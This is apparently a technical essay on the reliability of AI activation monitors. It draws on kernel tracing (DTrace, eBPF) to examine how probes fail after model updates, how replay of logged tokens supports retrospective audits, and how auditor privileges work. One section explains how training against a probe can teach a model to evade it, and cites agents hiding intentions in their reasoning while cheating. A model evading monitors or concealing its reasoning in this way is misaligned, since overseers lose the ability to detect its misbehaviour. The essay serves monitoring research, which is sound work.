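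The variable `pid`, the number of the process that fired a tracing probe, is Stable/Stable/Common. The variable `curthread`, which points to the kernel's record of the current thread, is Stable/Private/Common. The name `curthread` will still work in a script after an upgrade, but the layout of the record may have changed.

When a statement combines several items, the compiler takes the lowest level among them for each part of the label. In `x += curthread->t_pri`, the user's variable `x` is Stable/Stable/Common and `curthread` is Stable/Private/Common, so the statement is Stable/Private/Common. An operator can print these labels without running the script. The operator can also set a minimum, such as Evolving/Evolving/Common, and the compiler will reject any script that falls below it.

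Oracle says of function boundary tracing that "nothing about it is Stable". It classifies the provider and event names as Evolving and the module and function names as Private in both name and data. For the probe `fbt:ufs:ufs_mount:entry`, this means the vendor makes some effort to preserve `fbt` and `entry`, but none to preserve `ufs` and `ufs_mount`.

A stability label records the vendor's promise, which the compiler cannot check. If a user includes a C header file that describes kernel structures, the compiler marks those structures Stable, on the assumption that the user takes responsibility for them. Oracle warns that users can mislead themselves this way.

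### How much Linux kernels change

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Unstable Foundations of eBPF-Based Kernel Extensions*, measured how much kernels change. Their tool, DepSurf, lists the functions, data structures and other items that a compiled kernel offers and compares them with the ones an eBPF program needs. They applied it to 25 Ubuntu kernels, covering 17 versions over eight years, five processor architectures and five configurations.

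Between one long-term release and the next, about two years apart, up to 10 percent of functions disappeared and up to 6 percent changed their arguments or return type. The compiler removed many more functions. In a typical kernel, it merged 32 to 36 percent of them completely into their callers, leaving nothing for a probe to attach to. It merged another 9 to 11 percent at some call sites but not others. (The paper's introduction gives 36 percent for this second group, but its measurements do not support that.) For example, the compiler merged `vfs_fsync` into a system call defined in the same source file, but not into callers in other files. A probe on `vfs_fsync` therefore attaches normally but misses every call made through that system call.

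Linux also has tracepoints, which resemble DTrace's statically declared tracing probes. Many engineers use tracepoints because they expect them to be stable, yet up to 5 percent disappeared between long-term releases and up to 16 percent changed. In one case, kernel developers replaced the tracepoint `kmem_alloc` with a similar one, knowing that this would break some tools.

Zhong and colleagues then examined 53 eBPF programs, nearly all from a collection that large companies use in production. For 83 percent of the programs, at least one of the 25 kernels in the study lacked something the program needed or had a different version of it. Few of those programs would work correctly on all 25 kernels, but 83 percent is not the failure rate on any given machine.

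System calls are a safer choice, but not a perfect one. The arm64 architecture lacks 44 system calls that x86 has, including `open` and `chmod`, because newer calls replace them. Many kernels also cannot trace the 32-bit system calls that they still accept to support old programs. A malicious program could use those calls to escape a monitor, so an auditor who records deletions through system calls should check whether the machine accepts 32-bit calls.

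### Two years to repair biotop

biotop, one of the 53 programs, monitors disk activity. It attached to two kernel functions, `blk_account_io_start` and `blk_account_io_done`, and recorded the time between them. During the development of Linux 5.16, a programmer rewrote both as small inline functions. The change was harmless to the kernel, but it left biotop with nothing to attach to.

The new kernel came out three months later, and a new release of Fedora, a major Linux distribution, followed four months after that. Another five months passed before a user reported that biotop failed to attach. Its developers first tried attaching it to two functions that the original pair called, but this also failed because the compiler had merged one of them into its caller without being told to. The developers then proposed two new tracepoints for the start and end of a disk operation, and the kernel's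 maintainers accepted them eight months after the report. The corrected biotop and a kernel with the tracepoints both reached Fedora's users five months later.

The repair took about two years, and nobody reported a problem during the first year. Kernels released in that time still lack the tracepoints, so biotop remains broken on them.

### Loud and silent failures

The failure of biotop was easy to notice because it produced an error message and no data, but other changes cause no error. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a program that prints the names of deleted files by attaching to `do_unlinkat`, a kernel function that deletes files. The program reads the function's second argument, which points to a record containing the file's name. Before Linux 4.15, that argument pointed directly to the name. On those older kernels, the program would attach and run, but it would treat the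 text of the name as the record and print the wrong output.

A change of unit also produces no error. The kernel function `account_idle_time` used to receive a time in clock ticks and now receives it in nanoseconds. A tool written for the old version still gets a number, but it is at least a million times too large.

| Change in the kernel | Effect on an eBPF program | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
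| function or tracepoint removed, or function merged into all its callers | cannot attach | an error before the program runs |
| field removed from a data structure | does not compile or load | an error before the program runs |
| arguments reordered or given a new type | reads the wrong value | often nothing |
| function merged into some of its callers | misses some calls | nothing |

eBPF programs are prone to the third kind of failure because they read arguments from processor registers, which have no types. D scripts that use the argument types supplied by function boundary tracing should turn some of these failures into errors.

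DepSurf can also find many of them in advance. It takes 104 seconds on average to analyse a kernel and less than a second to analyse a program, so a developer could check every tool before each kernel release. This is possible because a kernel's debugging information lists its functions, arguments and structures by name and type. An updated model comes with no such list of what its activations represent, so a developer has to test an activation probe to find out whether it still works.

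### Activation probes on updated models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The four kinds of probe detected harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and requests that a model should refuse. The twelve updates included several forms of quantisation and LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains small additional matrices instead of all the weights. Varying the layers and training samples as well brought the total to 2,520 tests. Duan counted a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05 as a large drop, and a final AUROC below 0.70 as a failure.

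| Update | Tests with a large drop | Tests that ended in failure |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 1–3% | 0% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 43% | 14% |
| LoRA on a quantised model | 54% | 14% |

The probe's subject also mattered. Across all the updates, 57 percent of the tests for personal information had a large drop, compared with 36 percent for harmful requests and 8 percent for requests to refuse. One fine-tuning dataset taught the model to remove personal information from text, which may partly explain the 57 percent. But fine-tuning on safety behaviour did little damage to the refusal probes, so training that targets a probe's subject does not necessarily stop the probe from working.

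AUROC understates the harm to an audit of rare events. For the high-stakes probes, the median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes cases they caught at a false positive rate of 1 percent fell by 12 percentage points.

Tsatsos (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Tsatsos trained a probe for harmful requests on each of four base models, which had learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants. Each probe was then applied, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by distillation. Distillation here meant further training on 800,000 examples prepared with a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The probes' training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests with similar wording, such as how to kill a Python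 process and how to kill a person.

The AUROC of the transferred probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, although distillation changes a model more than most fine-tuning does. Tsatsos also measured the direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one and found that it had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC.

These results look inconsistent with Duan's, but both studies used XSTest. Duan used it for probes that detect requests a model should refuse, and those were the most stable of the four kinds. The distinction in that dataset may be unusually durable, so a developer should not assume that a probe for personal information or deception would last equally well.

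The probes' thresholds held up worse than their rankings. Tsatsos tested the probes on a second set of prompts, some of which sounded harmful but were not. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of these harmless prompts on the base models and 38 to 68 percent on the distilled ones. A company that kept its old threshold after such an update could get more flags even if its users behaved as before.

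All these successors descended from the model on which the probe was trained. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that revealed the trigger carried over between sleeper agents with the same base model, but not to those with a different base model. An auditor should therefore expect to need a new probe when a developer trains a new model from scratch.

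### Features on updated models

Sparse autoencoders also have a mixed record. Tsatsos summarises a 2024 study in which Kissane and colleagues applied autoencoders trained on base models to the corresponding chat models. When the base autoencoder's output replaced the activations of the chat version of Mistral-7B, the model kept 98.85 percent of its performance at predicting text, compared with 99.01 percent for an autoencoder trained on the chat model itself. For an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, however, the base autoencoder reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly. A later study by Galichin and colleagues found that features often remained relevant in the chat model but became active in different patterns. A feature's old label can therefore be misleading even when the reconstruction is good.

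*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) tracked how well dictionaries worked over successive generations of models trained on their own output. In Gemma, the dictionaries' reconstructions got much worse in the deeper layers, but tests of individual features showed no consistent decline. Reconstruction error therefore does not reliably show whether a particular feature still works.

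Quantisation barely affected the linear probes, but it can damage features considerably. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, applied one fixed dictionary to the original and quantised versions of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. A feature counted as surviving if its values before and after quantisation had a correlation above 0.9 on the same text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

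| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity | Features that survived |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | 99% |
| 7 | −5.6% | 81% |
| 6 | +4.0% | 51% |
| 5 | +17.7% | 28% |
| 4 | +46.1% | 12% |

At 7 bits the model predicted text slightly better, but nearly a fifth of its features degraded. An operator who checked only the model's performance would have approved the change. At 6 bits, every feature that did not survive was blurred rather than lost, with a correlation between 0.5 and 0.9. Features with high peak values were the most likely to survive.

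These results probably differ from those for probes for two reasons. Duan quantised the model here by simple rounding, whereas the probe tests used methods designed to limit the damage. The measures also differ. A probe can keep its AUROC if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones, even when every score has changed a little, but a feature had to reproduce almost the same pattern from token to token. An auditor who wants to use a dictionary on a quantised model should test the particular features that matter, preferably on the quantised version that users receive.

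### Why a stale probe gives no error

After an update, layer 16 still exists under the same name in PyTorch and still returns 4,096 numbers per token. The probe multiplies them by its 4,096 weights and returns a score, even if the update has changed what the numbers represent. The server would report an error only if the new model had no layer 16 or returned a different number of values per token.

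In the earlier example with two numbers and three concepts, the direction for file deletion was (1, 0). Suppose fine-tuning rotates every activation by 30 degrees, so that the direction for deletion becomes (0.87, 0.5), but the auditor still uses the old one.

| Text | Reading before the update | Activation after it | Reading with the old direction | Reading with the new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
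| about deletion | 1 | (0.87, 0.5) | 0.87 | 1 |
| about deletion, in French | 0.5 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| a poem about something else | −0.5 | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.5 |

The auditor can no longer use the old direction to distinguish a French text about deletion from an unrelated poem. The model still represents the difference, though, and the auditor can recover it with the new direction.

Real probes often do better than this because activations have thousands of entries. Suppose the activations instead turn by 30 degrees towards a third entry that was previously always zero. The three readings shrink to 0.87, 0.43 and −0.43, but AUROC does not change because it depends only on their order, which stays the same. However, the French text, which used to score above a threshold of 0.45, now scores below it. Tsatsos found signs of something similar in the distilled models, where the old probes kept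 more of the separation between safe and unsafe prompts than one would expect from the angle alone.

Duan found that the information had usually moved rather than disappeared. New probes trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98 percent of the lost AUROC. Retraining can therefore repair a probe, but only after someone notices the failure, which Duan stresses is invisible without a new measurement.

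### Stability labels for a model

None of these studies assigns DTrace's labels to the parts of a model, so the labels below are argued by analogy from their results.

| Item | Name stability | Data stability | Dependency class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of layer 16 | Evolving | Private | one set of weights |
| Feature 1,203 in a dictionary | Private | Private | one dictionary and one set of weights |
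| Activation probe named "cyberattack request" | Stable | Private | one set of weights and one threshold |

The name of a layer's output should have DTrace's stability label Evolving, because it usually stays the same as long as the developer keeps the same architecture. The output's data should be labeled Private, since further training can change what any direction in the activation represents. A feature's number should also be Private, because retraining a dictionary on the same data produces a different list of features.

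Of the three, the activation probe has the most durable name, because the operator chose it and can attach it to any classifier. This also makes it the easiest to misread. A chart labelled "cyberattack requests" looks continuous across an update even if the classifier behind it has stopped working. DTrace's `curthread` also combines a Stable name with Private data, but the D compiler reports both stability levels on request.

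Operators could adapt DTrace's minimum setting to make this failure visible. They could store each activation probe with a fingerprint, a short code computed from the weights on which they last tested it. If any weight changed, the code would change, and the server would refuse to run the probe until someone had tested it again. Probes would also need retesting on quantised copies, even though most still work after quantisation.

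### Maintaining a probe across releases

DTrace handles unstable function names by offering declared probes that the vendor maintains. If Sun's engineers rewrote the function that wakes threads, they could move the `wakeup` probe to the new code and keep its name and meaning. biotop's repair followed the same principle. It became possible once the kernel's maintainers agreed to mark the start and end of a disk operation themselves.

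A model developer could offer maintained activation probes in the same spirit, with a written definition of, say, a request for help with a cyberattack. But the developer would have no line of source code to move. To keep the same promise, it would have to measure the probe again at every release:

1. It would need a fixed set of labelled test prompts that it never uses for training. The set should include harmless requests that look harmful, because Tsatsos's probes made most of their errors on those.
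2. For every version in service, including fine-tuned and quantised ones, it would measure the share of harmful requests caught and the false positive rate at the threshold in use. AUROC alone would miss a shift in the scores.
3. It would repeat the false positive test on recent traffic, since users change as well.
4. It would run the old and new versions on the same stored prompts and publish both counts. Auditors could then separate a change in the probe from a change in what users ask.

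A probe that fails these tests can be easy to repair. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and updated models and used the pairs of activations to fit a conversion from new to old. In the two-number example, this amounts to turning each new activation back by 30 degrees before applying the old direction. The conversion repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The standard was lenient, because a probe had to recover only half of its lost AUROC, but on average the probes for personal information and harmful requests returned almost to their original level. The method requires the old model, so a developer who wants to use it after an update is released needs to keep the old weights.

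Duan also trained a program to predict which probes an update would damage, using only information available before any test on the updated model. Using its predictions to order the tests revealed failures sooner than using simpler rankings. The predictions can help testers decide what to test first, but Duan does not offer them as a substitute for testing.

A probe for deception would take more work to maintain. A request for help with a cyberattack means the same thing whichever model receives it, so the developer can reuse the labelled prompts. But whether an answer is deceptive depends on what the model giving it believes, and a new model may have different beliefs. The developer would therefore have to collect new examples and label them, which is the hardest part, at each release.

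### When a monitor's verdict enters training

If a monitor's results influence a model's training, the model can come to evade the monitor without anyone intending it. Counting calls to `write` does not change how the kernel writes data. A malicious program may be designed to evade a monitor, but this requires a person who knows about the monitor and wants to evade it.

Suppose a developer penalises the model during training whenever an activation probe gives a high score. The score is $s = w \cdot x + b$, where $w$ is the probe's weight vector and $x$ is the activation, and training changes the model's weights in whatever way lowers the score. The model may stop producing harmful answers, or it may produce the same answers with activations nearly at right angles to $w$, so that $w \cdot x$ is small. The penalty treats both outcomes as equally good. For a probe with 4,096 weights, there are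 4,095 independent directions in which an activation can change without affecting the score.

In the two-number example, if an update moved the model's activation for deletion from (1, 0) to (0, 1), the old probe would score it zero even though the model could still delete files.

OpenAI found a similar effect in written reasoning rather than in activations. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to look for misbehaviour. *CoT Monitoring* reports that adding a monitor of this reasoning to the training reward made agents more capable and better behaved when the optimisation pressure was mild. Under too much pressure, the agents learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning while still cheating at a significant rate. *CoT Monitoring* suggests that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", giving up the gains from such training to keep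 the reasoning informative.

It is less clear that activation probes have the same problem. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) argues that a developer can train a model against them and still monitor it. The study compared fixed probes with probes that the researchers updated or retrained after each change to the model. An updated probe can follow activations that move away from the old direction, which removes the easiest way to evade the probe. The training also included a term that kept the model's answers close to those of the original. On a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, the method gave a better balance of safety and usefulness than two established alternatives, with fewer training examples. It is unclear whether this would hold for a much larger model under stronger pressure.

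A probe's verdicts can also influence the next model indirectly. A developer may remove flagged conversations from its training data, or try several versions of a model and release the one with the fewest flags. Both practices favour models that the probe does not flag, whether or not they behave better, though the effect is weaker than that of penalising flags directly in training. A developer could guard against this by reserving one probe for audits and keeping its verdicts out of training, data selection and the choice of which model to release. An auditor who finds fewer flags after an update should ask whether the developer took this precaution, because the decline could mean that the model improved, that the probe no longer works on it, or that training taught the model to avoid the probe.

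## Recomputing activations later from logged text

An auditor can often recompute a language model's past activations, because they follow almost entirely from the model's weights and the tokens it processed. If the operator kept both, the auditor can run Tuesday's tokens through the same weights on Wednesday and read the activations, even with a probe that did not exist on Tuesday. This method, called replay, is an important advantage over auditing a kernel, where a tracing probe attached on Wednesday records nothing about Tuesday.

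### Why a kernel is harder to replay

A kernel's state depends on when each network packet arrives, when each disk operation finishes, and which processor reaches shared memory first. Ordinary logs contain almost none of this. DTrace's speculative tracing can't supply the missing information afterward, because the user has to choose the probes and start the script beforehand.

Some tools record enough of a computer's run to repeat it later. *Decoupling dynamic program analysis from execution in virtual environments*, by Chow, Garfinkel and Chen, describes Aftersight, which records a virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Nearly all processor instructions give the same result from the same inputs, so Aftersight saves only what comes from outside, such as network data, keystrokes and clock readings, along with the timing of interrupts. A second machine can then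 reproduce every instruction, including the kernel's, and run an analysis "not foreseen during the original run".

In an earlier test, the recording software slowed standard programs by 5 percent on average, though the worst case was a slowdown of 2.6 times. Starting and shutting down Windows XP produced a log of only 776 kilobytes. But the software could not replay a virtual machine with more than one processor.

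*Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) presents rr, a debugging tool that records selected programs instead of a whole machine. It saves the results of their system calls and the points at which execution switches between threads. To find these points again, rr counts the conditional branches that the processor has executed and compares the contents of its registers. It runs only one thread at a time, because threads on separate processors could change shared memory in an order that rr cannot record. Programs with little parallel work take less than twice as long as usual, while highly parallel ones slow down much more. rr recreates very little of the kernel's state, and it stops programs from using the GPU directly.

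Aftersight and rr have to be recording when the event happens. A model server's ordinary logs may already contain enough.

### Running the recorded tokens again

Apart from rounding, chance enters a model's answer only when the software picks the next token. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 60 percent and "reject" 40 percent, and the software picks "reject". Every later activation depends on the word "reject" and not on the draw that produced it. For text input, the activation at layer ℓ and position *j* is a function of the weights *W* and the tokens up to that point:

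$$h_{\ell,j} = F_{\ell}(W;\ t_1, t_2, \dots, t_j)$$

The log already contains the outcome of every draw. During replay, the auditor feeds in "reject" as the next token, whatever the model would pick this time, so there is no need to repeat the random sampling. A replay has five steps:

1. Choose the conversations, either all of them or a random sample.
2. Load the weights that produced the answers, in the same number format.
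3. Feed in the complete token sequence, including the operator's standing instructions, the results of any tools and the model's own answers.
4. Read the activations at whichever layers the new probe needs.
5. Store each score with its request number.

Because all the tokens are known in advance, the server can process them in parallel, as it does a prompt. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this often handles three to five times as many tokens per second as generation. No user is waiting, so the auditor can run the model without compilation or CUDA graphs and use ordinary PyTorch hooks. Replaying an agent's conversation is also harmless, because the recorded tokens include the results of its commands and none has to run again.

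A token ID stored as a 32-bit integer takes four bytes, while the layer outputs for one token took 262,144 bytes in the earlier example of a model with 8 billion parameters. An operator who stores only the tokens therefore needs 1/65,536 of the space, as much as one probe score per token would take, and can recompute any of the layer outputs later.

The log should contain token IDs as well as text, because the same text can correspond to more than one token sequence. A model might produce "unlock" as "un" and "lock", while the software that splits text into tokens would treat it as a single token. *T1* (2026) describes a training system for agents that avoids this problem by training on the tokens the model sampled rather than a re-tokenized copy.

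Software can also add text that nobody typed. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the instructions, as Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*. When their tests ran past midnight, the new date alone raised the measured divergence between GPUs by up to 37.6 percent. An auditor who used such a template in March to rebuild January's prompts would give the model the wrong date.

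### Why the numbers still differ slightly

Even with identical tokens and weights, the recomputed activations may not match the originals to the last bit. Computers round after every addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which it rounds up to 1,010.

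A GPU program divides a long sum into parts and adds the partial results. The division may change with the batch size, so a request's activations depend slightly on how many other requests share the pass. Willison (2025) quotes a Thinking Machines Lab blog post that identifies this dependence as the main reason model services give varying answers. The post points out that a typical forward pass has no additions whose order depends on which parallel calculation finishes first, the cause engineers had often blamed. *DiFR* cites a test in which one prompt produced 80 different answers in 1,000 runs, even with greedy decoding. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that fixing the seed of the random number generator removes the randomness of sampling but does not make the arithmetic repeatable.

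GPU programs can add numbers in the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that with such programs an 8-billion-parameter model gave identical output in all 1,000 runs, with an overhead of about 61.5 percent. Later work reduced the overhead to about 34 percent. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that one request requiring exact repeatability forces its whole batch onto the slower programs, which cut throughput by 56 percent in one test.

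A company may also have replaced its GPUs by the time of the audit. The manufacturer's software chooses different programs for different GPU models, and these programs can add numbers in different orders. Cooper and colleagues wrote replacements for the model's large matrix multiplications that add in the same order on every GPU. In seven test cases, the results were bit-for-bit identical on three generations of Nvidia GPU. Attention and some smaller operations still used the ordinary software.

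An auditor who uses such programs only for the replay will get the same reading every time, but that reading may still differ slightly from what the live server computed. For a probe, the useful measure is how often a difference that small changes the classification.

### How often a probe's verdict changes

In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (September 2026), Khatri tested this on versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Khatri trained 768 probes on two simple tasks, to classify film reviews as favourable or not and text messages as spam or not. Khatri ran the models with batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16, in a 32-bit format and two 16-bit formats, and compared the final-layer probes' classifications of the same example in two runs that differed in batch size or format.

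| Where the probe reads | All verdicts that changed | Where the generated tokens matched | Where they diverged |
|---|---|---|---|
| end of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

At the end of the prompt, where both runs had read the same text, 0.076 percent of the probe's verdicts changed. With generated text, the rate was 0.12 to 0.15 percent if the tokens matched and reached 12.9 percent if they had diverged, because the probe was then reading two different answers. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, changing the batch size altered the first generated token in 2.1 percent of cases, and by the 20th token a quarter of the pairs had different tokens. In the 32-bit format, changing the batch size altered none of 201,960 verdicts.

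Replay uses the recorded tokens, so its error rate should resemble the column for matching tokens. An auditor who sent the prompt again and let the model write a new answer would risk the much higher rates in the last column. This is an inference, because Khatri compared pairs of ordinary runs, but Khatri does recommend running generated text through the model again before probing it. The rates for matching tokens may be slightly too high, because Khatri compared tokens at only four positions and some of the pairs counted as matching probably differed between them.

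Most of the changes did not show up in overall accuracy. At the 20th token, accuracy moved by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because nearly as many verdicts changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. An auditor who wants to test a replay should therefore run a sample twice with different batch sizes and compare the verdicts one by one.

In Khatri's tests, the share of positive cases caught at a 1 percent false positive rate changed by at most 0.34 percentage points. But the tasks were easier than most audits, and the batches were small for a commercial service. Probes for rare events use strict thresholds, and their classifications could be less stable if more examples score near the threshold.

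### Expert routing and compressed caches

None of those models had a router that selects experts. When two experts have nearly equal scores, a small rounding difference can change which one the router selects. Part of the layer's output then comes from different weights, which makes the difference large. *Miles v0.1* (2026) gives the example of a token that went to experts 2 and 7 the first time and to experts 2 and 8 the second.

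In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often recomputation selects different experts. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 2,048 mathematics problems in the serving program SGLang, then ran the same tokens through a separate training program. About 10 percent of the routers chose different experts, and 94 percent of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. A replay in SGLang would presumably match better. But some servers limit how many tokens an expert can accept, so a token's experts can depend on other users' requests in the same batch.

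The remedy is to log the router's choices and impose them during the second run. Ma and colleagues did this to stabilise training, and it halved their measure of the difference between the two programs' token probabilities, from 0.0015 to 0.00075. The same measure was 0.00064 for a similar model without experts. For the larger gpt-oss model, which has 36 layers and uses four experts per token in each, this would add 144 numbers per token to the log. At four bytes per number, as in *Miles v0.1*, that is 576 bytes, far more than the token takes but 1/360 of the size of the layer outputs.

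Some servers save memory by compressing the values they store for later attention steps to 8 bits. A replay without the same compression causes a smaller mismatch in the activations. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues could typically detect this compression from 1,000 to 5,000 output tokens, so its effect is small but systematic. An auditor also has to repeat any changes that the operator's own hooks made to the activations.

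Software faults need similar care. *DiFR* mentions a bug at Anthropic that for weeks kept the most likely tokens from being selected, which led to Thai or Chinese characters in English answers. Replay still works after such a bug because the recorded tokens already include its effects. If a bug had instead corrupted the calculations within a layer, a replay on repaired software would show what the model should have computed rather than what it did compute.

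Operators can make such mismatches detectable by saving a fingerprint of some activations. In *DiFR*, the server multiplies an activation by a fixed random matrix, which condenses thousands of numbers into a few. The auditor does the same during the replay and measures the distance between the two results. This comparison detected a model with 4-bit weights after two output tokens.

### What the original computation adds

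*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether a monitor loses anything by working from rebuilt activations. The monitor was a copy of the audited model with small trained additions that became active only after the conversation ended. It answered one question about the conversation and could use the conversation's whole stored state to do so.

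In the main task, a model read an anecdote and judged whether its author was in the wrong, after the user had hinted at an answer. The monitor had to detect whether the model would have answered differently without the hint. The researchers also ran every case without the hint, so they knew the monitor's correct answer. Over five training runs, monitors trained on the live state of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model performed almost identically to monitors trained on a state rebuilt from the recorded tokens. The conditions were favourable, since each request ran alone and the software and number format stayed the same.

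They then tested how much worse a monitor would perform if the model processed a similar conversation instead of the original. They trained separate monitors on a paraphrase, on the same words pasted into a single message, and on the same conversation with a note added at the start. Every monitor had to predict the model's behaviour in the original conversation. The table gives each monitor's AUROC for separating cases where the hint changed the answer from cases where it did not.

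| What the monitor read | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| the same words in one message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| the conversation after an added note | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| the original conversation | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On average, the original computation added between 0.004 and 0.014 over the strongest alternative. For the smaller Gemma model, the gain was too small to distinguish from zero. The gain was often larger on the hardest examples, where a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour.

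For this kind of task, these results weaken the stronger claim that activations hold a private record of why a model acted, because a model that only reread the conversation produced activations that were nearly as informative. They do not show that an auditor could work from text alone, since every monitor in the table read the audited model's activations. The models also answered in single tokens with no written reasoning, and the researchers had not trained them to conceal anything.

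The comparison gives auditors a reason to replay the exact tokens in their original format. Oldfield and colleagues obtained even the "original" activations in the table by replay, so a faithful replay captures all of that small advantage. Pasting an old conversation into a new message loses part of it. In a second task, where a model reviewed code, the loss was 0.036 for one model and 0.053 for another.

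### Live and retrospective auditing

Replay happens too late to stop an answer halfway or hold back an agent's command, as a live probe can. It also requires running the model a second time. The second run might take a fifth to a third of the original time for generated tokens, but it takes about as long as before for prompt tokens, because the server already processed those in parallel the first time.

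In return, the auditor can choose a question after the conversations have taken place, and ask others later. If somebody improves the probe, the auditor can apply both versions to the same conversations.

Aftersight also offers a compromise between the two approaches. The second machine replays the recording shortly after the first machine makes it, and the operator can hold back outgoing data until the analysis catches up. The operator of an AI agent could similarly have spare GPUs replay each response, and delay the agent's next command until they return a score. This would keep slow measurement code out of the live server, but users would wait longer for every step.

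### A fault discovered in month three

Suppose a company starts using an AI code reviewer in January and fine-tunes it on 1 February. In March, an engineer finds that it approved an insecure change. The contributor's note claimed a colleague had already approved the code. When the engineer deletes that sentence and reruns the request, the reviewer rejects the change. The company wants to know whether the January version had the same fault. It saved no activations in January, but it kept the tokens and weights from that month.

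A text search finds 200,000 approvals from January with a similar claim in the note. The auditor can't tell from the text whether the claim caused the approval, since the reviewer would also have approved a good change with such a note. The auditor removes the claim from a random 4,000 of these requests and runs each one several times on the January weights. If the reviewer now usually rejects the code, the claim probably caused the approval. The auditor uses half of the resulting labels to train a probe and the other half to measure its errors. A probe trained on the March model might not work on January's activations.

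At 2,000 tokens each, the 200,000 conversations contain 400 million tokens and take up 1.6 gigabytes. Storing an 8-billion-parameter model's layer outputs for those tokens would have taken about 105 terabytes. A server that replays 30,000 tokens a second can recompute them in less than four hours.

Suppose the probe catches 80 percent of the approvals that depended on the claim and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. If it flags 25,000 conversations, the earlier formula for correcting a count puts the number of affected approvals at

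$$\frac{25{,}000 - 0.05 \times 200{,}000}{0.80 - 0.05} = 20{,}000$$

The 4,000 test cases could have given a similar estimate without any probe, but the probe narrows the search for the affected approvals. The auditor can check the 25,000 flagged conversations by running them without the claim, instead of checking all 200,000. About 16,000 of the flags should be correct, and the probe would miss roughly 4,000 affected approvals. If rounding changed 0.15 percent of the verdicts, as in Khatri's tests, it would affect 300 conversations, far fewer than the probe's own errors.

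The plan fails if the company deletes its logs after 30 days, as it might for privacy. The company could still make an estimate from a random sample kept for longer, but it could not identify most of the affected changes. If it had kept the logs but discarded the January weights, it could run January's conversations through the February version. The activations would come from a different model reading the January model's answers, and reruns without the claim would test the wrong version. An outside auditor also depends on whoever holds the logs and weights.

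Even a successful replay cannot undo the approvals. The company would still have to find the insecure changes and repair the software that contains them.

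## Who may attach a probe and how the result can be trusted

The engineers who traced the slow server in Colorado worked for the company that ran it, so they could use any script they liked, and nobody had a reason to mislead them about the results. An outside auditor of a commercial AI model is in a weaker position. A company that suspects its coding agent of deleting files can usually trace the agent as freely as Sun's engineers traced their server, because it controls the computer the agent runs on. But the model often runs on its developer's machines, and the company can only send it text and receive text back.

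### DTrace's privileges

By default, Solaris reserves DTrace for the superuser, the account with full control of the machine. An administrator can give other users three privileges, which Oracle describes in its guide:

| Privilege | What the holder can observe | Whose work the tracing can slow down |
|---|---|---|
| `dtrace_proc` | the holder's own processes | mainly those processes |
| `dtrace_user` | the holder's own processes, including their system calls | every process, slightly |
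| `dtrace_kernel` | the kernel and the programs running on it | the whole machine |

Limits on what a user can see need to be separate from limits on how much they can slow the machine. A user with the `dtrace_user` privilege sees system calls only from processes they already have permission to examine, but enabling those probes adds a little work to every system call on the machine. Oracle recommends `dtrace_proc` for users who need to understand their own programs, since it doesn't let them see into other people's.

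The privileges also limit what a user can change. A user with `dtrace_proc` can stop their own process or write to its memory. A user with `dtrace_kernel` can examine the whole kernel but cannot use the actions that halt, crash or delay it, which require full privileges. Even the superuser must start DTrace with `-w` to use any destructive action, according to Oracle's *DTrace Destructive Actions*.

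All these rules protect the machine and its users from the person tracing, but they don't protect that person from the administrator, who could withdraw a privilege, edit the output or move the work being traced to another machine. An outside auditor needs that protection, though Sun's engineers did not.

### Weaknesses in eBPF's checker

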